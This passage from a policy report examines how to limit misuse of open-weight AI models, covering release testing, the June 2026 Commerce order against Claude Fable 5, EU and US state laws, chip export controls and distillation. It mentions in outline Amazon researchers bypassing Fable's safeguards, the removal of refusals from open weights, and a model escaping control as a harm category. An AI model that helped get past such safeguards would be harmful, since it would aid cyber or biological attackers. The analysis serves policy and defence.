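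Records from real networks would also help test whether open weights favour defenders. If they do, organisations should find and fix flaws sooner after a major open-weight release, and attackers should exploit fewer of them before the fixes are installed. Simply comparing the months before and after a release would not be enough, because new closed models come out in the same months.

Amodei wants rigorous pre-release testing to answer the question. Such tests can show whether a model writes exploits or gives accurate laboratory advice, but not how quickly hospitals will install updates, so they mostly measure how much a model could help attackers.

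In biology, the main uncertainty is how much a model helps someone in the laboratory. Amodei is probably right that defence is slow, but that matters much less if models add almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success. The completed laboratory trials used models from 2025 and were too small to rule out either a modest benefit or none. The most useful new evidence would come from a larger trial that tests a recent open-weight model with its refusals removed and has participants work only on harmless organisms.

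### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 15 October 2026), by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Making these predictions before an attack happens will make it harder for anyone to reinterpret the evidence afterwards.

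The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper described several of his expectations to the Harvard Gazette, and each requires different evidence.

| Casper's expectation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The main dangers are cyber, biological and chemical | Compare the method of the first attack that passes the threshold |
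| The attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Examine seized devices and suppliers' records |
| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | Give the models the same tests, with safeguards off and equal budgets |
| There is a credible risk of a major attack within months, or a year or two | Compare many such forecasts with what happens |

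Almost any case would fit the expectation about the attacker's model unless someone decides in advance which closed models count as poorly safeguarded. Otherwise people could put a closed model in that category simply because an attacker had got past its safeguards. An independent body could prevent this by rating the main models' safeguards every few months, before any attack.

Investigators would also need to agree on what makes an attack AI-enabled. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people had asked models about making substances such as the poison ricin. If an attacker asks a chatbot about a poison and then uses a conventional bomb, the model may have contributed nothing to the deaths. A reasonable test is whether the model supplied something the attacker needed and would have struggled to get elsewhere. The billion-dollar threshold is also a problem, because a ransomware attack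 could easily cause that much damage without being terrorism.

How easily investigators can detect the use of AI would also affect the result. The supplier of a closed model might identify the attacker's account within days, but if the attacker used a private copy and destroyed the computer, investigators might never learn that AI was involved and could record the first major AI-enabled attack as an ordinary one.

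The prediction about open-weight cyber ability should be the easiest to check, since checking it requires only a good set of tests. Casper bases the prediction on the observation that open models stay about six months behind closed ones. GLM-5.3 had already come close to the older Mythos Preview at building exploits but did less well at complete attacks, so the tests would need to include both.

The timing of a first attack is much harder to judge. Casper expects something to happen eventually but is careful not to give a date. If the chance of a major attack were 20% a year, there would still be a 64% chance of two years without one.

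## Rules for developers and for access to hosted models

To slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, governments can regulate developers before they publish a model's weights, or restrict the hosted access they sell. In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models worldwide within hours. No government could switch off a model worldwide once its weights were public. The European Union, California and China have rules that cover some open-weight developers, but as of early December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring tests before release.

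### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of cyber ability, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise any requirement for a licence or approval to release a model.

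Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. As with the later 5.2 versions, the public got Fable and only selected partners got the less restricted Mythos, here for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce treated access to the hosted models as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

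David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

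Anthropic later tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass added very little risk. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and the tests don't rule out a worse bypass that nobody had found yet.

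The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both of Anthropic's models, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The compulsory order had therefore produced much the same cooperation that the voluntary framework was meant to encourage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, calls the arrangement essentially a licensing regime that the government officially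 denies having.

### Whether access to Fable was an export

Commerce cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. These notices take effect immediately, without public consultation, and Commerce had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

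Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The main legal objection to applying this rule to Fable is that its users send prompts and receive answers but never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release of the model's technology.

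The Commerce Department's past advice supports the objection. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered that access.

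Commerce could reply that customers can copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing source code from the finished program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do that, yet the rules don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison isn't decisive, because distillation may be much easier.

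One could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. An article in Just Security explains that this would be hard to administer because the rules are designed for separate transfers between known parties, while a model can produce unlimited answers for anonymous users. The letter also named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

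The order was also much broader than the stated danger. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which did not settle whether the department had the power to issue it.

Other critics objected to the process. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the government for bypassing its own voluntary framework ten days after creating it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for a standard way to assess a model's risks and for remedies in proportion to the problem. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear standards and a fair process. These are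 good reasons to want a better law, but they don't show that a government should never withdraw a hosted model.

### Why the order would not work on published weights

The June order was effective because every Fable user depended on Anthropic's service. The government did not have to find the users or prove that any of them meant harm. The order was also crude, because a company that can't tell its users apart has to cut off all of them. Anthropic's security partners lost access to Mythos for two weeks, and lost part of the head start they were supposed to have over attackers.

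If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June. The letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more, but Anthropic would have had no technical way to disable the existing copies. If 10,000 people each had a copy and 99% of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any of the remaining holders could pass theirs on.

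US export law would have been an obstacle too. The rules generally exclude published technology and software, which the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. This exclusion reflects constitutional protection for free access to information. A developer may therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign company, but not to share weights it has already published. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion for Fable. That seems doubtful because, although Fable was widely used, its weights were never public.

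The Biden administration kept the same distinction in the first export rule for model weights, issued in January 2025. The rule created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of some closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight ones, so each strong open release could have removed more closed models from control.

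This was a sensible way to avoid restricting American companies for no benefit, but it meant the rule couldn't slow the spread of capabilities through open-weight models. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the administration's approach as a policy of non-enforcement. Even if fully enforced, the rule would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, a foreign open-weight model.

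Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model developed in the United States, the last one is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. Hosted access is another chokepoint, since a supplier can refuse customers who seem to be distilling its model. Other possible chokepoints are earlier in the supply chain, such as the sale of advanced chips to foreign developers.

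The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more narrowly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track goods by their serial numbers. The June case is a partial counterexample. Fable was not a physical good, but the order still cut off foreign users because they all had to go through one company. The argument is much stronger for published weights, which have no serial numbers and no single supplier.

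Cutting off a hosted model can also make open-weight models more attractive. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this and two other launches as responses to American policy. Z.AI could not have trained a model in a day, so the order can only have affected the timing and the advertising. But customers learned that they could lose an American hosted model overnight, and Kahn reports that more American businesses were talking about open models afterwards.

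### What the EU requires of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts some open-source developers from part of its rules for general-purpose models. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design, under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and distribute the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

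The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

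Kimi K3 shows how the threshold works. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token of text, so for K3's 104 billion active weights

operations ≈ 6 × 104 billion × number of training tokens

K3 would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot has not said how many it used, but a model of this size could easily have been trained on more. K3 may not qualify for the open-source exemption in any case, because its licence requires large hosts to enter a separate agreement. The Commission's guidelines treat such commercial restrictions as incompatible with the exemption.

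The Act applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, which under the guidelines includes putting the weights on a public hub. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU. A company with European customers has good reason to comply, but fines would be much harder to collect from a developer with no staff, sales or assets in the EU.

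These rules do not let regulators approve a model before its release. A developer can run its own tests, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and publish the weights. The Commission can later order the developer to withdraw or recall the model, but recalling an open-weight model mostly means deleting the official listing. The duties are therefore most useful if the prospect of a fine makes developers more careful before they publish.

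Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that, so the individuals who post altered models on hubs mostly fall outside these rules, though other laws may apply to them.

By 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a new product liability directive that treats AI as a product. It can make developers pay for death, injury or property damage caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. This should increase the share of harm that developers pay for. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and victims would still have to show that the model was defective and caused the damage.

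### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. Covered developers must publish a report on a new model no later than its release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

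Like the EU, California requires disclosure rather than permission. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for such large companies, but a developer that misdescribed its tests would also risk its reputation.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. K3, the largest open-weight model of July 2026, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, not counting later training, so it quite possibly falls under the EU's strictest rules but not California's.

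New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds are similar to California's, and it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill that also requires developers to report incidents.

Neither California nor New York limits its rules to American companies. California's definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model, and New York's law applies to models deployed or operating in the state. But a state can do little to a Chinese developer that only publishes weights and has no office or customers there. It has more influence if the developer sells hosted access to people in the state.

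| Rule | Who is covered | Duties around release | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary open-source models | Developers with a qualifying free licence | Copyright policy, training-data summary | Yes, if the model is available in the EU |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, with a representative in the EU |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published report, incident reports | In principle, but hard to enforce |
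| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers, similar thresholds | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | In principle, but hard to enforce |
| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | Early access for the government | Only if they volunteer |
| China | Public-facing services in mainland China | Security assessment and filing | Yes, if they serve the mainland public |

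### Federal testing is still voluntary

In November 2026, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* still described the federal approach as voluntary. Under the June order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A Chinese open-weight developer is unlikely to volunteer. American testers can download its model once it is public, as they did with GLM-5.2, but that is too late to prevent the release.

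The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and tests. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government failed to finish in time, developers could release the model anyway.

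A review of one or two months is substantial compared with a lag of four to seven months in cyber. During the review, the government could warn the makers of vulnerable software. The review would do less to delay open-weight equivalents from abroad, because foreign developers could keep improving their models while an American developer waited. It would add the most protection when an American company was about to publish weights that nobody else could match.

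Gottheimer has also proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices and barring agencies from buying software that relies on them. This could protect agencies from flaws in those models, but it would not affect criminals' access to the same weights.

Congress was considering several other approaches at the end of the year. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, under which the government could stop a release only by asking a federal judge to block it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model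 escaping control.

Going to court would give developers the protection from arbitrary orders that Anthropic lacked in June, but it takes time. The delay matters less for a hosted model, which a company can still withdraw after the judge rules. For open weights, the judge would have to rule before the upload, so the bill would work only if the government learned of the release early enough.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also called for a power to stop a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not kept pace. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Crowell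 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that this division will make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### China's reviews and its support for open models

China already requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They argue from this that rules before release need not seriously damage an AI industry, which is a fair reply to the claim that any such rule would let China take the lead.

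China's system is a weaker template for controlling open weights. Its 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer such services. They also cover foreign services aimed at that public, which the authorities can block. Much of the review concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model can pass without anyone testing whether modified versions of it could help someone attack a foreign hospital.

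The Chinese government has meanwhile encouraged open models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promised support for open-source communities, but ChinaTalk found that this encouragement had not come with funding.

In mid-2026 China's Commerce Ministry held meetings on limiting foreign access to Chinese AI. It could do this through its catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export, to which it added recommendation algorithms in 2020. But Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's by late September, so the ministry had evidently not imposed a general ban by then. Official pressure may have led Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed in November, but the company's plans for its cloud business are enough to explain the decision.

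Chinese restrictions on publishing weights would probably slow the spread of capabilities more than any comparable American rule, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Beijing might impose such restrictions to keep an economic or military advantage rather than to prevent misuse. The effect on criminals abroad would be similar either way, but foreign defenders who rely on Chinese models would also stop getting better ones.

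### Staged access for vetted users

Governments and developers have options between a ban and full release, such as staged access, in which a developer first gives a model to vetted users and widens access as it learns more. Anthropic usually keeps two levels of access open indefinitely, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the partners with access to September's Mythos 5.1 as working in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

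The main benefit of vetting users is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them, as the partners with early access to Mythos Preview did. Vetting also makes the June problem easier to solve, because a government can exclude some users without cutting off the rest if the company already knows who they are. The exception of 26 June worked this way because it applied to organisations that Anthropic could identify.

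Vetting users doesn't prevent all misuse. An attacker can steal a partner's login, and a trusted organisation may employ someone who misuses the model. Adding partners lets defenders get more done but also creates more accounts to protect. Monitoring therefore still matters after a user has passed the checks.

Releasing an open-weight model in stages adds protection only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage, publishing the weights. Canceling is hard after the developer has announced a date to customers and investors. A regulator could help by requiring developers to state in advance which test results would make them keep the weights private.

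### Tiers of openness

A regulator could also use test results to decide how openly a developer may release a model. Testers would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it for harmful tasks and compare it with what was already public on a fixed date. If it added little danger, the developer could publish the weights. If it was dangerous only in virology, the developer might remove that knowledge and then publish the weights, if further tests showed that others couldn't easily restore the knowledge. If it could carry out whole cyberattacks, the developer would keep it hosted and reserve its strongest abilities for vetted users.

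Such a system would let most models through and restrict only a few, but its tests would make mistakes. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are too dangerous to publish. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, they will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average. About two-thirds of the restricted models would therefore be safe, and one dangerous model would still get through for every 200 models tested.

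A developer can appeal against a mistaken restriction and publish a few months later, so a quick second test would remove much of the harm. Nothing similar can repair a mistaken release. This is a reason to set the threshold cautiously for biology, where one error could be disastrous and defences are slow, and more permissively where defenders can adapt quickly.

The tiers should also be able to change. The regulator could let a developer publish a model's weights once software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit, or once people can get the same ability from other public weights. Without regular reviews, a temporary restriction could easily last for years after it stopped protecting anyone.

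Like any national rule, tiers would bind only the developers a government can reach. If only American companies had to keep models with a certain capability hosted, without releasing their weights, customers who needed weights would turn to Chinese models. The rule would still help if American developers would otherwise have been the first to release weights with that capability, but it would achieve very little once a foreign equivalent was public.

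### Do these designs favour incumbents?

Critics worry that staged access and tests strengthen the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can afford a team to run evaluations and deal with officials, while a start-up may run out of money during a two-month delay. Large companies are also likely to get vetted access first, because they are easy to check and already know the developers. Anthropic's position adds to the worry, because it is one of the main supporters of such rules and sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

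The usual response to concerns about burdening smaller developers is to exempt them. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill covers only companies with very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would impose many new duties on Anthropic but none on a university or a young start-up.

This reply is good at present, when dangerous capabilities first appear at very large companies, but it weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A company could then reproduce it and stay below even the EU's threshold. The company might also earn too little to meet a revenue threshold, and it could publish the weights without testing them.

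Lowering the thresholds every year would cover such companies, but also many harmless models and more of the small developers that the exemptions are meant to protect. Another option is to start with a cheap automated test for every new model that comes near the best public models in cyber or biology, whatever its developer's size. Only models that scored unusually high on it would need expensive testing, which the government could pay for when the developer is small.

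Governments can help defenders by widening access for vetted users. The June order directed agencies to make AI security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few of these organisations have staff who could use a model such as Mythos well, even if they passed the vetting. A shared security service that already has access could check their systems, so each organisation would not need its own account.

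## Controls on chips, copying, hosting and laboratory supplies

A government that can't make a foreign developer test its models can still restrict what the developer needs to build the next one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and it is easier when the developer can copy answers from a stronger model. Governments can also make attacks harder, because attackers may need a company to run a large model for them and, for a biological attack, laboratory materials.

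| Control point | Suppliers | Who bears most of the cost | Effect once a model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | One dominant designer and one main manufacturer | Chip sellers, foreign data centres, Chinese developers | Slows the next model, not the existing one |
| Answers from frontier models | A handful of laboratories | The laboratories and their heaviest users | Slows the next model, not the existing one |
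| Hosting | Many companies, but fewer for the largest models | Hosts and their customers | Reaches hosted use but not private copies |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies | DNA suppliers and research laboratories | Still works, because an attacker still needs the material |

### From selling chips to renting them

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designs most of these chips and has most of them made in Taiwan by one company, TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the United States forbids sales to China of Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips but considers requests for the H200 case by case. China's government discourages companies from buying American chips, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba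 and Tencent.

For several years Chinese companies could get around these rules by renting computing time on chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether renting out computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

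The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed. For example, if a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a large Chinese customer, its operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that already had such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

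The rule requires a separate licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

### What 750 chips can do

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, puts this at roughly 750 H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 750 of them would do

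750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year

In a year, 750 H100s could perform just under 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Kimi K3 would have reached that threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, so a developer limited to 750 H100s would take over a year to train a similar model. A developer could rent 750 chips at each of several data centres, but the rule adds together the chips at linked centres that share work. Centres without fast links would be difficult to use for a single large training run.

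The limit still allows many other uses. The same 750 chips could run about thirty copies of K3, and O'Brien and colleagues used only two chips for each attempt to restore dangerous biology knowledge to small models. The rule can therefore slow the training of new frontier models but not the modification of existing ones.

The rule's official text focuses on foreign governments using advanced AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. Preventing terrorism or crime isn't the rule's main purpose, and any effect on criminals would be indirect, through fewer or later open-weight releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also removed the January 2025 export control on closed models' weights, which the government had never enforced.

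The rule may not survive a court challenge, for much the same reason as the June order against Fable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers. Congress has not passed the bill. The department has a somewhat stronger argument this time, because it can attach conditions to the sale of physical chips that US law already covers.

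### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also obtain chips illegally. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, identifies three likely routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and companies whose ownership is hard to trace. C4ADS could document only small sums for the first two. Tom's Hardware reports $1.7 million of recent university purchases and $13.4 million of chips routed through other countries. Much larger estimates rely on trade statistics, court cases and models of the chip supply.

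In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although countries also classify goods differently and sometimes record the wrong origin.

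In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that $510 million of this equipment allegedly went on to China. The prosecutors allege that the defendants used substitute servers to deceive auditors.

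Inspections can also fail to establish whether chips were smuggled. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

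Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. If that counts only the power drawn by the chips, it equals about 2.1 million H200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's entire supply, including rented chips, equals 2.8 million H100s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three-quarters of that supply would be smuggled. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and the rest of the data centre, it equals about a million chips, or somewhat over a third of the supply. That is close to an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half.

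These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that controls have limited China's computing power without cutting it off. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power, yet Chinese models are only about six months behind. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability sixfold a year, making up for a 16-fold disadvantage would take about 19 months. The much shorter lag suggests that Chinese developers also compensate in other ways, such as distillation. However, national totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because American companies split their chips between several competing models and hundreds of millions of users.

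Critics of chip controls cite this short lag as evidence that the controls don't work. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, notes that Z.AI released a competitive model that ran on only eight Nvidia H20s, about six months after the US government put the company on its list of restricted foreign firms. But a model that runs on eight chips may have needed thousands for training. The release shows that controls didn't stop Z.AI, but not how good the model would have been without them.

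### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said Moonshot expected its major releases to be a year or more apart, up from about six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

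The reported delay at Z.AI began too early for the November rule to have caused it. The company had hoped to release GLM-5.5 in the month the rule took effect, and one source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast based on the company losing all access to overseas computing power. It might lose only part of that supply, because the department can grant licences and some computing power falls below the rule's threshold.

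The sources are also anonymous, and a developer may prefer to blame American policy for a late model. Some evidence of disruption is firmer. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe instead, where the rule's worldwide restriction on data centres still applies.

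If Moonshot's release interval did double, its newest public model would be six months old on average rather than three. That would put it about three months further behind the frontier, assuming each model was as close to the frontier at release as before. This would be a useful delay compared with the lag of four to seven months in cyber, but only if no other developer released comparable models in the meantime. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size. Amazon and Mistral also publish weights, and the rule does not stop them from getting chips.

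Developers with domestic chips will suffer less. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for long enough to train leading models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but says the change could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to later restrictions. The rule may therefore delay Chinese developers now but make later controls on them less effective.

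### Stopping large-scale copying

Distillation should be easier to control than smuggling, because only a few laboratories have models worth copying and every copied answer passes through their computers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, up from the 16 million it had reported in February. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says the performance of its K3 model came from design changes, not distillation.

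A laboratory can limit how many requests each account may send, check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and show customers only a model's final answer. Request limits force someone copying a model to use more accounts. At February's average of about 670 exchanges per account, 200 million exchanges would take about 300,000 accounts, which would be hard to create and run without leaving a pattern. But limits do little against someone who needs only a small number of very good answers. Training s1-32B took 1,000 worked examples, which one account could collect in ten days at 100 a day.

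There is some evidence that these measures work. Reuters' sources said safeguards had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. Chan says distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage when a developer refines a model for particular tasks. He therefore expects anti-distillation measures to affect smaller updates first, while limits on computing power would affect the long training runs behind flagship models.

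According to one source, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get answers from Anthropic and OpenAI. One laboratory with weaker protections and a good enough model can therefore undo much of the others' work. The laboratories could reduce this problem by sharing information about suspicious accounts, or a law could set the same minimum checks for all of them.

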